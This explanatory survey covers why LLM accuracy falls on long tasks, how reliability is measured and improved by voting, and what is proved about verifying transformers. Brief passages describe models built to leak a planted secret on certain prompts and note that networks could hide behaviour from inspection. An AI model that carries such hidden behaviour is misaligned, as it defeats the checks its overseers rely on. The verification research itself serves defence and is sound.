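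The formula fitted well in almost every case, with some systematic deviations. For example, it overestimated Flash's accuracy at reversing short lists. It failed completely for ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different algorithms for different lengths, in which case no single effective model exists. They then wrote a prompt that made the model split the numbers into digits, reverse and pair them, add each pair and carry. With this prompt, Pro's accuracy followed the formula.

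That supports their explanation, but the best-fitting q for Pro on this task was 0.56, and half a direction is hard to interpret. On the chain of linear formulas, q was 13.9 for Flash and 1.0 for Pro, though both models chose between the same possible answers. It is also unclear from the data how the noise grows. Growth like √c fitted as well on average as growth like c, and the researchers preferred c because its values of q were easier to interpret.

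If attention strays to irrelevant tokens, labelling each digit with its place should help. Raju and Netrapalli tested this by having Flash turn the numbers into polynomials before multiplying, so that the digit in the hundreds place became the coefficient of x². According to their fitted curves, this raised the length at which Flash is right half the time from about 8 digits to about 17, which is longer than Pro's length with the ordinary prompt.

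The form of the accuracy formula is derived from assumptions that nobody has checked against a trained model's weights. Its parameters r and q are fitted to test results and have to be fitted again for each model, task and prompt. The formula gives the average accuracy over inputs of a given length, so users can't use it to predict which 50-digit sums the model will get wrong.

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on replacing letters, adding numbers and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. A constant error rate did not fit the results for any of the 19 combinations of model and task. In each, accuracy stayed high and then collapsed around a characteristic length, which ranged from 7 to 344 steps. Four formulas with two parameters described the collapse about equally well, and typically agreed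 to within 6% on where it happened.

One of those formulas, exp(−β₀Nα^(N−1)) for N steps, falls far faster at large lengths than Raju and Netrapalli's. But accuracy at those lengths is too close to zero to measure with the 100 or so problems that Hou and colleagues used for most lengths. They say the mechanism remains open. The sudden collapse in accuracy is well established for these tasks, but a formula's good fit is only weak evidence for any particular cause.

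### Models that read their own mistakes

Hou and colleagues take the collapse as a sign that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. Sinha and colleagues tested a version of this idea. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and then one word per turn. The model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

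Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was, an effect they call self-conditioning. A possible reason is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with more of them.

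Larger models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but errors in the history made them less accurate too. Qwen3 models that wrote a chain of thought before answering were largely unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They seemed to work out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers.

Self-conditioning can't cause the first mistake, because it requires an earlier mistake in the context. So it doesn't change the probability of a flawless output, which depends only on the error rates before the first mistake. It does make recovery harder, which matters when the specification allows a model to correct itself. The error rate before the first mistake can still rise for other reasons, such as a longer context, and smaller models got worse by turn 100 even with a flawless history.

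*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* proposes a simple equation for the effect.

A 2026 paper models the failure probability at each step as a base rate plus a constant w times the sum of all earlier failure probabilities, so the probability grows by a factor of 1 + w per step. With a base rate of 0.1% and w = 0.01, it would reach about 14% by step 500. The equation is an assumption meant to build intuition, and the paper doesn't fit w to any data.

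Sinha and colleagues also turned LeCun's formula around. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps a model can do with an overall success rate of s is

ln(s)/ln(p)

If a model gets each step right with constant probability p, it has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error at p = 99%, and 693 steps at p = 99.9%. A gain of 0.9 percentage points in single-step accuracy therefore makes the feasible task ten times as long. This calculation is an illustration, since experiments in the same paper show that p isn't constant. The experiments also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. With a chain of thought, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without one, even the largest models tested couldn't get past six.

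### Tasks measured in hours

Real work doesn't divide into equal steps, so some researchers measure a task by how long it takes a person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to *Agent economics*, the best agents in METR's 2025 data had horizons of roughly 2.5 to 5 hours. Horizons were doubling about every seven months at the time, so those figures are well out of date for current models.

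Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard rate explained METR's results on research and engineering tasks fairly well. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute, given success so far. If it is constant, the success rate declines exponentially with task length, as in LeCun's formula, but length is measured in minutes of human work instead of tokens. An agent that completes half of five-hour tasks would complete a quarter of ten-hour tasks.

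Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve called the Weibull distribution:

P(success at length t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the time scale, and k determines how the hazard changes with length. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is less than 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model and mostly close to 0.6, while the estimate for humans was about 0.37.

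For the agent with a five-hour horizon, a k of 0.6 raises the success rate on ten-hour tasks from 25% to 35%, but lowers it on short tasks. With a constant hazard, the agent would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to about four minutes, and with k = 0.6 only up to about 15 seconds. A third curve, which METR uses, fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody really knows how long a task can be before reliability drops below 99%. All of these curves are fitted, and they differ most at the high success rates that some users need.

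A falling hazard looks like the opposite of the sudden collapse that Hou and colleagues found. One possible explanation is that METR's tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks are hard, and an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of a hard task and a 5% chance in each hour of an easy one. It fails on 27.5% of the tasks in the first hour. Most of the tasks that remain are easy, so the failure rate drops to 20.5% in the second hour, although no task has become easier. In the experiments with addition and letter replacement, all the problems of a given length were much alike, so this effect was smaller.

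### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tackled compounding errors from outside the model. They used the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. With an error rate of one in a thousand moves, the chance of a flawless run under LeCun's formula is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵. In earlier tests, models asked to write out the whole solution failed beyond five or six disks.

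The new system makes a separate call to the model for every move. Each call contains a fixed strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The calls never include a long history of the model's earlier work, right or wrong. In preliminary tests, the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew.

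The system also takes votes. It repeats each call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and all its errors agree on a single wrong answer, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 99.9%, a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of getting all million moves right, and a lead of three about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes. Voting works much less well on long stretches of output, because complete sequences rarely match. Sinha and colleagues found only a marginal improvement when they had models vote on the result of many steps at once.

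Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that doesn't write a long chain of thought, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. They discarded answers that were very long or had the wrong format, since these were often signs of confusion. The run finished without an error, although one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

The voting formula is derived from assumed probabilities, and p comes from tests. The formula requires errors on the same move to be independent across calls. In a preliminary check of 10,000 moves, each run twice, the model got no move wrong both times. In the full run, though, when long or badly formatted answers were counted, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict, so discarding those answers mattered.

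The task was also unusually convenient, because the researchers supplied the strategy and every step had one right answer. A short ordinary program could have solved the puzzle, but they chose it to test whether a model can carry out a known plan. Most tasks don't come with a plan that divides so cleanly into steps.

Voting also lowers accuracy wherever a wrong answer is the most probable one. If the model were right only 40% of the time on a particular move, requiring a lead of three votes would reduce that to 23%, and a single move like this could ruin the run. Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rate from a random sample of moves, which could easily miss one bad position in a million. To be sure of success beforehand, they would have needed to know that the model favours the right move in every position the run would reach.

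## Can any procedure check a transformer on every possible input?

Only a check of every possible input can rule out rare errors completely. Many people argue that no such check can exist, because computer scientists have proved that no program can verify all others. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to show that no procedure can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether its outputs are acceptable. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) goes further and treats verifiability and general intelligence as permanently in conflict.

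### The argument from the halting problem

The argument goes back to Alan Turing, who proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. If such a program H existed, someone could write another program that runs H on its own code and then does the opposite of what H predicts, looping forever if H predicts that it will stop and stopping otherwise. H would be wrong about that program, so H cannot exist. Problems that no program can solve in every case are called undecidable.

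In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, no checker can tell, for every program, whether it adds correctly, because such a checker would solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program P stops on an input x, we could give the checker a new program that takes two numbers, runs P on x, and then outputs the sum of the numbers. The new program adds correctly if P stops on x, and otherwise never gives an answer. As Gumbau Mezquita points out, the theorem covers only properties of behaviour. It's easy to check, for instance, whether a program's description has at most 100 states.

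Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that works for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs. For example, a two-sentence proof shows that Bollig's small network returns the larger of its inputs. A transformer's forward pass always stops, because the number of layers is fixed. If the prompt has a maximum length, there are finitely many prompts, so a simple program can try them all, which makes the problem decidable. In practice that program would never finish, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens allow about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts.

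Gumbau Mezquita accepts this for a single finite system and describes the obstacle there as intractability. His broader claim uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. He argues that a system able to rewrite itself might turn into any finite configuration, so a guarantee would have to cover all of them. A language model with fixed weights stays in one configuration, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

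Rice's theorem applies to transformers if they can write a chain of thought of any length, which they can use as memory, and if the precision of their arithmetic can grow with the text. Transformers can then carry out any computation that a computer program can, which means they are Turing-complete. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) cites a proof of this by Jiang, Hahn and colleagues for transformers with softmax attention. No checker can therefore decide, for every such transformer, whether its final answers are always right.

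Real models have a limited context window and fixed precision. Under greedy decoding, the next token depends only on the tokens in the window, and there are finitely many possible windows. The model must therefore either stop or return to an earlier window and repeat itself forever. A checker could in principle detect either outcome.

Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems that are guaranteed to halt on every input. That removes the halting problem but does not by itself make verification decidable, as the next results show.

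### Does any input produce a given output?

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformers that read a whole sequence and accept or reject it in one forward pass. It examines the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether a given transformer accepts at least one input.

Many safety properties can be checked by answering this question. For example, to verify that a network accepts a file only if a value follows every key, one can search for a counterexample, a file with a missing value that the network accepts. If no counterexample exists, the property holds. When the test for a missing value can be built into a transformer, the search becomes a satisfiability problem for the combined network. Similarly, checking that a model adds correctly means determining whether it gives a wrong sum for any pair of numbers. Since satisfiability is about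 the simplest question of this type, Sälzer and colleagues argue that any hardness result for it carries over to more elaborate specifications. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) reports similar results for a rival architecture, so the difficulty isn't unique to attention.

Sälzer and colleagues prove that satisfiability is undecidable for an idealised class of transformers. The proof uses a puzzle with a finite set of tile types and rules about which tiles may be side by side or one above the other. The tiles form a triangle, with one tile in the top row, two in the next, and so on. The question is whether some triangle, of any size, follows all the rules, starts with one given tile and ends with another.

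No program can answer this for every set of tiles, because tiles can represent a computation. Each row describes a computer's memory at one step, and the vertical rules allow only the changes that its program would make. If the last tile stands for stopping, a valid triangle exists only if the program stops.

The transformer reads the triangle row by row as one sequence. With rows and positions numbered from 0, the rows take up positions 0, 1–2, 3–5, 6–9 and so on. The first two layers work out each tile's row and column from its position. The third layer has one attention head for the previous tile, one for the next tile, and one for the tile directly below. The tile below a tile in row i is i + 1 positions later. For example, position 4 is in row 2, and the tile below it is at position 7. The network then compares these neighbours with the rules, and a fourth layer combines the results.

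This four-layer network accepts exactly the valid triangles. It always halts and can easily check any single triangle, but the triangles can be arbitrarily large. A program that could decide whether such networks accept at least one input would solve the tiling puzzle, and therefore the halting problem.

The construction needs exact position numbers, however long the input. About 20 bits are enough to number a million positions and 40 to number a trillion, so the result also holds at logarithmic precision, where the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length. The construction also uses hardmax attention, in which only the positions with the highest score count. Sälzer and colleagues left open whether the result holds for softmax. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) reports that later work by Sälzer and others proved undecidability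 for softmax too, even without position encodings, as long as the precision has no fixed limit.

### Limiting the length or the precision

If the input length is limited to n, satisfiability is decidable for any class of transformers that a computer can run. Sälzer and colleagues give two results for how hard the problem is, depending on the notation used for n.

Complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the question. Checking a proposed counterexample takes one forward pass, which is quick relative to n. If n is written in unary, as a row of n strokes, the question is at least as long as the counterexample, so checking is also quick relative to the question. The class NP consists of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. For the idealised transformers, the unary version is NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem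 in NP.

In binary, though, a limit of a million takes only 20 digits, so a counterexample can be exponentially longer than the question. That makes the problem NEXPTIME-complete, where NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP with exponentially more time. For a given network and a given n, the task is the same however n is written.

A counterexample is a short proof that a property fails, but there may be no short proof that it holds. Feng and Stiller (2026) show this for secret leakage in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*. They build a model that reveals a secret exactly when the prompt solves a given logic puzzle. Deciding whether any prompt of limited length causes a leak is NP-complete, and certifying that none does is co-NP-complete. Unless NP equals co-NP, which most theorists doubt, there is in general no short, quickly checkable proof that a model has no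 leak. If the model samples its output and the specification allows a small probability of a leak, certification can be harder still, because the verifier may have to count random outcomes as well as search through prompts.

Fixed precision also makes satisfiability decidable, even without a limit on input length. Sälzer and colleagues consider networks whose position encoding repeats after a certain number of tokens. If such a network accepts a very long input, some stretch of that input can be removed without changing the result, because fixed-precision numbers can take only a limited number of values. So if the network accepts any input, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the network's size. Only inputs up to that length need to be considered, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME. With arbitrary position encodings at fixed precision, the problem is still decidable but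 NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME.

### Small transformers with huge counters

Bergsträßer and colleagues found transformers for which the shortest accepted input is far longer than that. In their model, each position attends only to the other position with the highest score, and a fixed rule breaks ties. Their hardness proof holds even if each position can attend only to earlier ones, as in a language model, and ties go to the latest.

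Their small example accepts sequences such as

0000a#0001b#0010c#0011b# … 1111b#

in which the binary number goes up by one each time and the letters follow certain rules. At each # sign, the network attends to the previous one and compares the four digits before each. The shortest accepted input has 16 blocks of six symbols. With 20 digits instead of four, the network grows only moderately, but the shortest accepted input has more than a million blocks.

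The full construction puts many of these sequences one after another. Each is a row of tiles, and the binary number in front of a tile gives its column. To find the tile in the same column of the previous row, attention looks for the latest earlier position with the same number. As in the triangle, the rows represent successive steps of a computation. Bergsträßer and colleagues choose a machine that counts in binary with 2ⁿ digits, from all zeros to all ones, which takes at least

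2^(2ⁿ)

steps. The transformer's size grows only polynomially with n, but its shortest accepted input has at least as many symbols as the machine has steps. That is 65,536 for n = 4 and about 10⁷⁷ for n = 8.

Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input, known as the emptiness problem, is EXPSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory exponential in the length of the problem's description. It is equally hard to decide whether two such transformers accept exactly the same inputs, as a developer might want to do for a model and its compressed copy.

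Every problem in NEXPTIME is also in EXPSPACE, and theorists generally expect EXPSPACE to be larger. The two papers are about different transformers. If they were about the same ones, their results would probably conflict. The networks in Sälzer and colleagues' NEXPTIME result average over positions and represent order with a repeating position encoding. Those of Bergsträßer and colleagues have no position encoding, but masking and tie-breaking let them pick out the latest position of a given kind. Cutting a stretch out of the input would break the counter.

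Small design changes affect the problem's complexity. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the problem drops to NEXPTIME if later positions are masked but ties go to the earliest position instead of the latest. In the small example, such a network would find the first # in the text rather than the previous one.

Language models mask later positions, but they use softmax and position encodings, so neither class describes them exactly. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compactly fixed-precision softmax transformers can describe such sequences.

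### Which results depend on unproved assumptions?

The undecidability results do not depend on any unproven assumption. Neither does the claim that the NEXPTIME-hard and EXPSPACE-complete problems need exponential time, because theorists have proved that some problems in NEXPTIME and in EXPSPACE need it whether or not P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps for a question of length n. The NP-complete problem, however, would have a polynomial-time algorithm if P equalled NP.

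| Transformers | Does it accept any input? | What follows about worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised, at unlimited or logarithmic precision | Undecidable | No algorithm works for all of them |
| Idealised, input limit in unary | NP-complete | No polynomial-time algorithm if P ≠ NP |
| Idealised, input limit in binary | NEXPTIME-complete | At least exponential time |
| Fixed precision, repeating position encoding | In NEXPTIME | Decidable; no lower bound from this result |
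| Fixed precision, any position encoding | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard | At least exponential time |
| One position per attention step, with masking | EXPSPACE-complete | At least exponential memory and time |

For the last row, Bergsträßer and colleagues give a stronger lower bound of doubly exponential time, but only under standard unproved assumptions.

A sharper kind of lower bound lost its support in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic released AI-generated refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem about whether some choice of true and false values for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. Lance Fortnow, who writes for the blog Computational Complexity, explains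 in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm takes time

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

apart from a polynomial factor. The exponent now grows slightly more slowly than n. By late November, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, could report a simpler refutation.

Before this, someone could have encoded a 3-SAT problem as a model, as Feng and Stiller do, and used the hypothesis to argue that checking the model takes at least 2^(cn) steps. That argument no longer works, though Fortnow notes that conclusions drawn from the hypothesis may still be true. None of the classifications in the table relied on the hypothesis. 3-SAT is still NP-complete, and P versus NP is still open.

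The new algorithm also does not give a faster way to check a transformer. Fortnow explains that it does not help with some other NP problems because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The same is true of transformers. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains about 17,000 bits of information, but a formula with a variable for each arithmetic step of a 3-billion-weight model would have trillions of variables. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

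### From all transformers to a trained one

None of these theorems shows that a particular trained model is hard to check. "NEXPTIME-hard" describes how the computing time for the worst cases grows as networks get larger, and the proofs' worst cases are networks designed to encode tilings or counters. Engineers regularly solve large satisfiability problems when they check chip designs, although the general problem is NP-complete. Some of the small networks that Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified had far too many possible inputs to test, but their internal structure made a proof possible.

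Feng and Stiller identify a kind of transformer for which an efficient check always exists. In all but its last layer, attention covers only a short window of nearby tokens. The last layer has a single head that averages over the whole prompt, and the output is yes or no. If that head computes A/B, where A and B are sums over positions and B is positive, the answer depends on the sign of

β + A/B

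where β is a constant. This is the same as the sign of βB + A, which is a plain sum. Each short stretch of the prompt contributes its own amount, so a verifier can build the worst possible prompt piece by piece, without trying every combination. But the class is narrow. With two layers that attend to the whole prompt, even with one head in each, certification is already co-NP-complete. Trained language models have dozens of such layers, so this shortcut isn't available for them.

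One can also check a trained model by running every prompt, if the set of prompts is small enough. Feng and Stiller planted secrets in models and ran 4,096 prompts for each secret. In 30 cases, the model leaked the secret on at least one prompt. A random sample of 256 prompts would have missed every leak in about 41% of those cases. Rounding matters even in an exhaustive check, since running the prompts in batches instead of one at a time changed the verdict in one of 48 cases.

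Nobody knows how hard verification has to be for large trained models and realistic sets of prompts. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that the evidence is mixed on whether training produces the compact transformers that make their problem hard. A model that loses accuracy on long sums probably doesn't contain a flawless counter with 2ⁿ digits. Its weights could still be hard to analyse for other reasons, and under cryptographic assumptions someone could build a network with hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection can find.

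In practice, transformers have proved harder to verify than simpler networks. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe substantial progress on feed-forward networks, including an annual competition for verifiers, but consider transformers "largely out of reach". The theorems apply to methods that are sound and complete for a whole class of transformers. Existing transformer verifiers are incomplete, so they can fail to certify a true property. None of the results above limits how often a sound but incomplete verifier can succeed on the networks people actually train.

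## What has been proved about transformers over a set of inputs?

One way to check a network on infinitely many inputs is to push the whole set through it at once. The verifier starts with a region that contains every allowed input and computes, layer by layer, a region that must contain every possible result. If the final region includes no forbidden output, the property holds for the whole set. This is bound propagation. In the notation of *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the claim to prove is

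for every x in X, Φ(x) is not in S

where Φ is the network, X the set of inputs and S the set of bad outputs. Most work concerns local robustness. There, X might contain every image whose pixels differ from those of a given photo by at most ε, and S every output with a different label. The largest ε for which the verifier succeeds is the certified radius.

### Intervals, lines and cases

Bollig's small network for the larger of two numbers computes

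ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

Suppose both inputs lie between 1 and 3, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 3.5. This is true because the larger input is at most 3.

The simplest method stores a lower and an upper limit for every number. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so the first term lies between 0 and 2. The second lies between 1 and 3, and the third is 0. Adding the limits puts the output between 1 and 5, which isn't tight enough.

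The limits are loose because the method treats the first two terms as independent, although both depend on x₂. The first term can reach 2 only if x₂ is 1, and the second can reach 3 only if x₂ is 3, so they can't reach these values together. In the extreme case of x − x, with x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range of −2 to 2, although the answer is always 0. In a deep network, each layer can make the limits looser.

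Linear relaxation keeps track of such dependence by bounding each result with a formula in the inputs. ReLU(z) isn't linear, but for z between −2 and 2 it never rises above the line (z + 2)/2. The output is therefore at most

(x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1

which is at most 4. Zonotopes, another common choice, write every number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1, so that x − x comes out as exactly 0.

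A limit of 4 is still too high, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the first ReLU passes its input through unchanged and the output is x₁. Otherwise, that ReLU gives 0 and the output is x₂. Neither x₁ nor x₂ can exceed 3, which proves the property.

Without splitting, the method is sound but incomplete. With enough splitting, a verifier can in principle prove or disprove any such property of a ReLU network, but 30 undecided ReLUs may require a billion cases. Good verifiers therefore adjust the lines to tighten the bounds and choose carefully where to split.

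### Why attention is harder

A ReLU takes one number, and its graph has two straight pieces. Attention multiplies queries by keys, applies softmax, and then multiplies the resulting weights by values. The queries, keys, weights and values all vary with the input.

If an attention head has two positions and the first score exceeds the second by d, where d is between 1 and 2, the first position's share is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), which lies between 0.73 and 0.88. The second position gets the rest, between 0.12 and 0.27. If the values are 10 and 8, the weighted average lies between 9.46 and 9.76. Interval arithmetic treats the two shares as independent, so it gives a wider range of 8.26 to 10.96. The upper limit is impossible because an average can't be higher than both values.

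Products cause a different problem, because no finite number of splits of the input ranges makes a verifier's flat bounds exact, whereas a single split is enough for a ReLU. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, their product forms a saddle-shaped surface, which a verifier can enclose between flat planes. At q = k = 0 the product is 0, but the planes allow anything from −1 to 1. Halving both ranges reduces the largest gap to a quarter of its size. In GPT-2, every attention score is a sum of 64 such products, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 scores per head.

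Layer normalisation adds a division by a quantity that also varies with the input. Some test networks instead use batch normalisation, which is linear after training because the numbers it uses are then fixed.

### Results on trained networks

Shi, Zhang and colleagues published the first verification algorithm for transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020). They applied linear relaxation to transformers of up to three layers that classify reviews as positive or negative, and computed a radius within which a word's embedding could move without changing the classification. A year later, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues introduced DeepT in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*. DeepT, which uses a form of zonotope, handled transformers of up to 12 layers and certified average radii up to 28 times as large as the previous best method. These radii are hard to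 interpret because most points near a word's embedding don't correspond to any word. DeepT also proved that some classifications stay the same under every combination of synonym substitutions from a list, which is closer to what a user might care about.

The annual competition VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on shared problems since 2020. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the 2026 results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with splitting. Of the 3,373 problems in the main track, it proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the coding tool Claude Code, came a close second.

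Few of the networks were transformers. The largest network was VGG-16, a non-transformer image classifier with 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The main transformer benchmark used two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 weights and two or three layers. The task was to prove that changing every pixel by up to 1/255 of its range would not change the label. With a limit of 100 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200.

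Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. It may be right, but this benchmark is bad at exposing mistakes because its designers removed images for which an attack easily found a counterexample. A faulty tool that certified everything would probably also score well. ACT lost points for 10 wrong answers on other benchmarks.

The same competition includes a set of image generators, some of them vision transformers, with up to 68 million weights. The best tools settled 20 of the set's 21 problems, but these problems vary only five input numbers, each within a small range.

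For text, the tools in the competition check only a small classifier with about 4,000 weights. A large model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier uses that list to decide, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. Researchers reworded each sentence in several ways and found the smallest box containing the resulting lists. The tools then check the classifier on every point in the box. The best tools proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. The proofs don't cover the large model, so a new rewording could fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

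*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes certificates for attention in the first two of the 12 layers of GPT-2's 124-million-weight version. Each certificate holds for all inputs near a given one. A full zonotope would need about 590,000 terms for each attention score, so the method computes limits directly from the formula for the score, which takes about a second per sample. Linear relaxation gave better results than intervals on small models but worse results on GPT-2. The certificates describe where heads attend and don't cover the remaining layers or the token that the model finally predicts.

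Deployed language models are far larger than the competition's two image transformers. Llama 3 8B has about 100,000 times as many weights as the larger of the two, and DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, has almost 9 million times as many. The image transformers also split each image into only 4 or 16 patches, while a language model's prompt can have many thousands of tokens.

Longer texts can severely weaken bounds even in simpler networks. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) measured this for recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. As the distance across the text grew from 1 to 1,024 words, the typical certified radius shrank by a factor of 8 to 77 for one design, the LSTM, and by a factor of at least 27,000 for another, the GRU. Recurrent networks usually depend less on distant words, so much of this shrinkage probably comes from loose bounds.

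### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of scale by treating the model as a black box. It runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common label. It can alter text by hiding words.

Suppose a model decides whether a 100-word message is abusive, and each copy shows it 10 words chosen at random. If an attacker replaces three words of the message, a copy contains none of them with probability

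(90 · 89 · 88)/(100 · 99 · 98) ≈ 0.727

On those copies, the model receives the same text as before and gives the same label. The attack can therefore change a label's share of the votes by at most 27.3 percentage points. If "abusive" had more than 77.3% of the votes, it keeps its majority no matter which three words the attacker replaces or what the new words are.

Nobody can run every possible copy, so the software estimates the share from a sample. If 8,200 out of 10,000 copies get the label "abusive", the true share is above 80% with 99.9% confidence. The software can then certify, with the same confidence, that no replacement of up to three words changes the result of the vote. The certificate doesn't cover inserted words, which would need a different calculation.

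Smoothing works for models of any size, but it requires thousands of runs for each message. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original model reading the whole message, and a model that sees only a tenth of the words will often be less accurate. Smoothing also needs a short list of possible labels, because long answers rarely match word for word.

### Verifying a simpler object

Researchers can also replace the trained network with something easier to analyse. C-RASP is a small programming language designed to match what transformers can compute. Its programs can count how many positions so far meet some condition. To recognise balanced brackets, for example, a program counts the opening and closing brackets and notes a violation wherever the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones. It accepts the text if there are no violations and the final counts are equal.

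*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* presents the first automatic method for verifying C-RASP programs. It translates them into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, in which each count becomes a running total. A tool called Kind2 then tries to prove a property for inputs of every length. For instance, it can prove that two C-RASP programs accept exactly the same strings, or find a string on which they differ. No method can always succeed, so Kind2 may find neither a proof nor a counterexample.

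In the same work, the researchers learned programs from examples by making random edits and mostly keeping those that helped. For balanced brackets, this produced a program that was right on 199 of 200 test strings. The researchers then supplied a correct reference program and added each counterexample from Kind2 to the training examples. After 21 rounds and about 70 seconds, the search found a program that Kind2 proved equivalent to the reference. This procedure worked for 15 of 18 test languages within the 300-second time limit.

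These proofs cover strings of any length, which testing cannot do. But the programs come from a search, not from the weights of a trained transformer, and existing translations into C-RASP work only for certain idealised transformers. To apply a proof to a trained model, someone would have to show that the model computes the same function as the program.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen come closer to this in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). They train transformers on small tasks, such as sorting short lists, under constraints that let software convert the result into a readable program. Wang, Wang and Kang break hand-built transformers down into basic operations, such as looking up the previous position, in *An Algebra of Transformers* (2026). They then use algebraic rules to verify constructions for tasks like matching brackets.

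*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third option, extracting a weighted automaton from the transformer. A weighted automaton has a fixed number of states, each with a weight, and it multiplies the weights by a matrix each time it reads a symbol. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for checking properties of such automata, such as whether two are equivalent.

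The first stage of the extraction rewrites attention as a recurrent network that keeps running totals of the numerator and denominator of the weighted average. These totals depend on the last token's query, but the network processes the earlier tokens before it reaches the last one. It would presumably need a separate set of totals for every possible last token, which is feasible in theory because the vocabulary is finite.

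The second stage builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output for that beginning joined to that ending. If the model counted the letter a, each entry would be the row's count plus the column's count. This table would have rank 2, so an automaton with two states could reproduce it exactly. For more complicated functions, a low-rank approximation of the table gives an approximate automaton.

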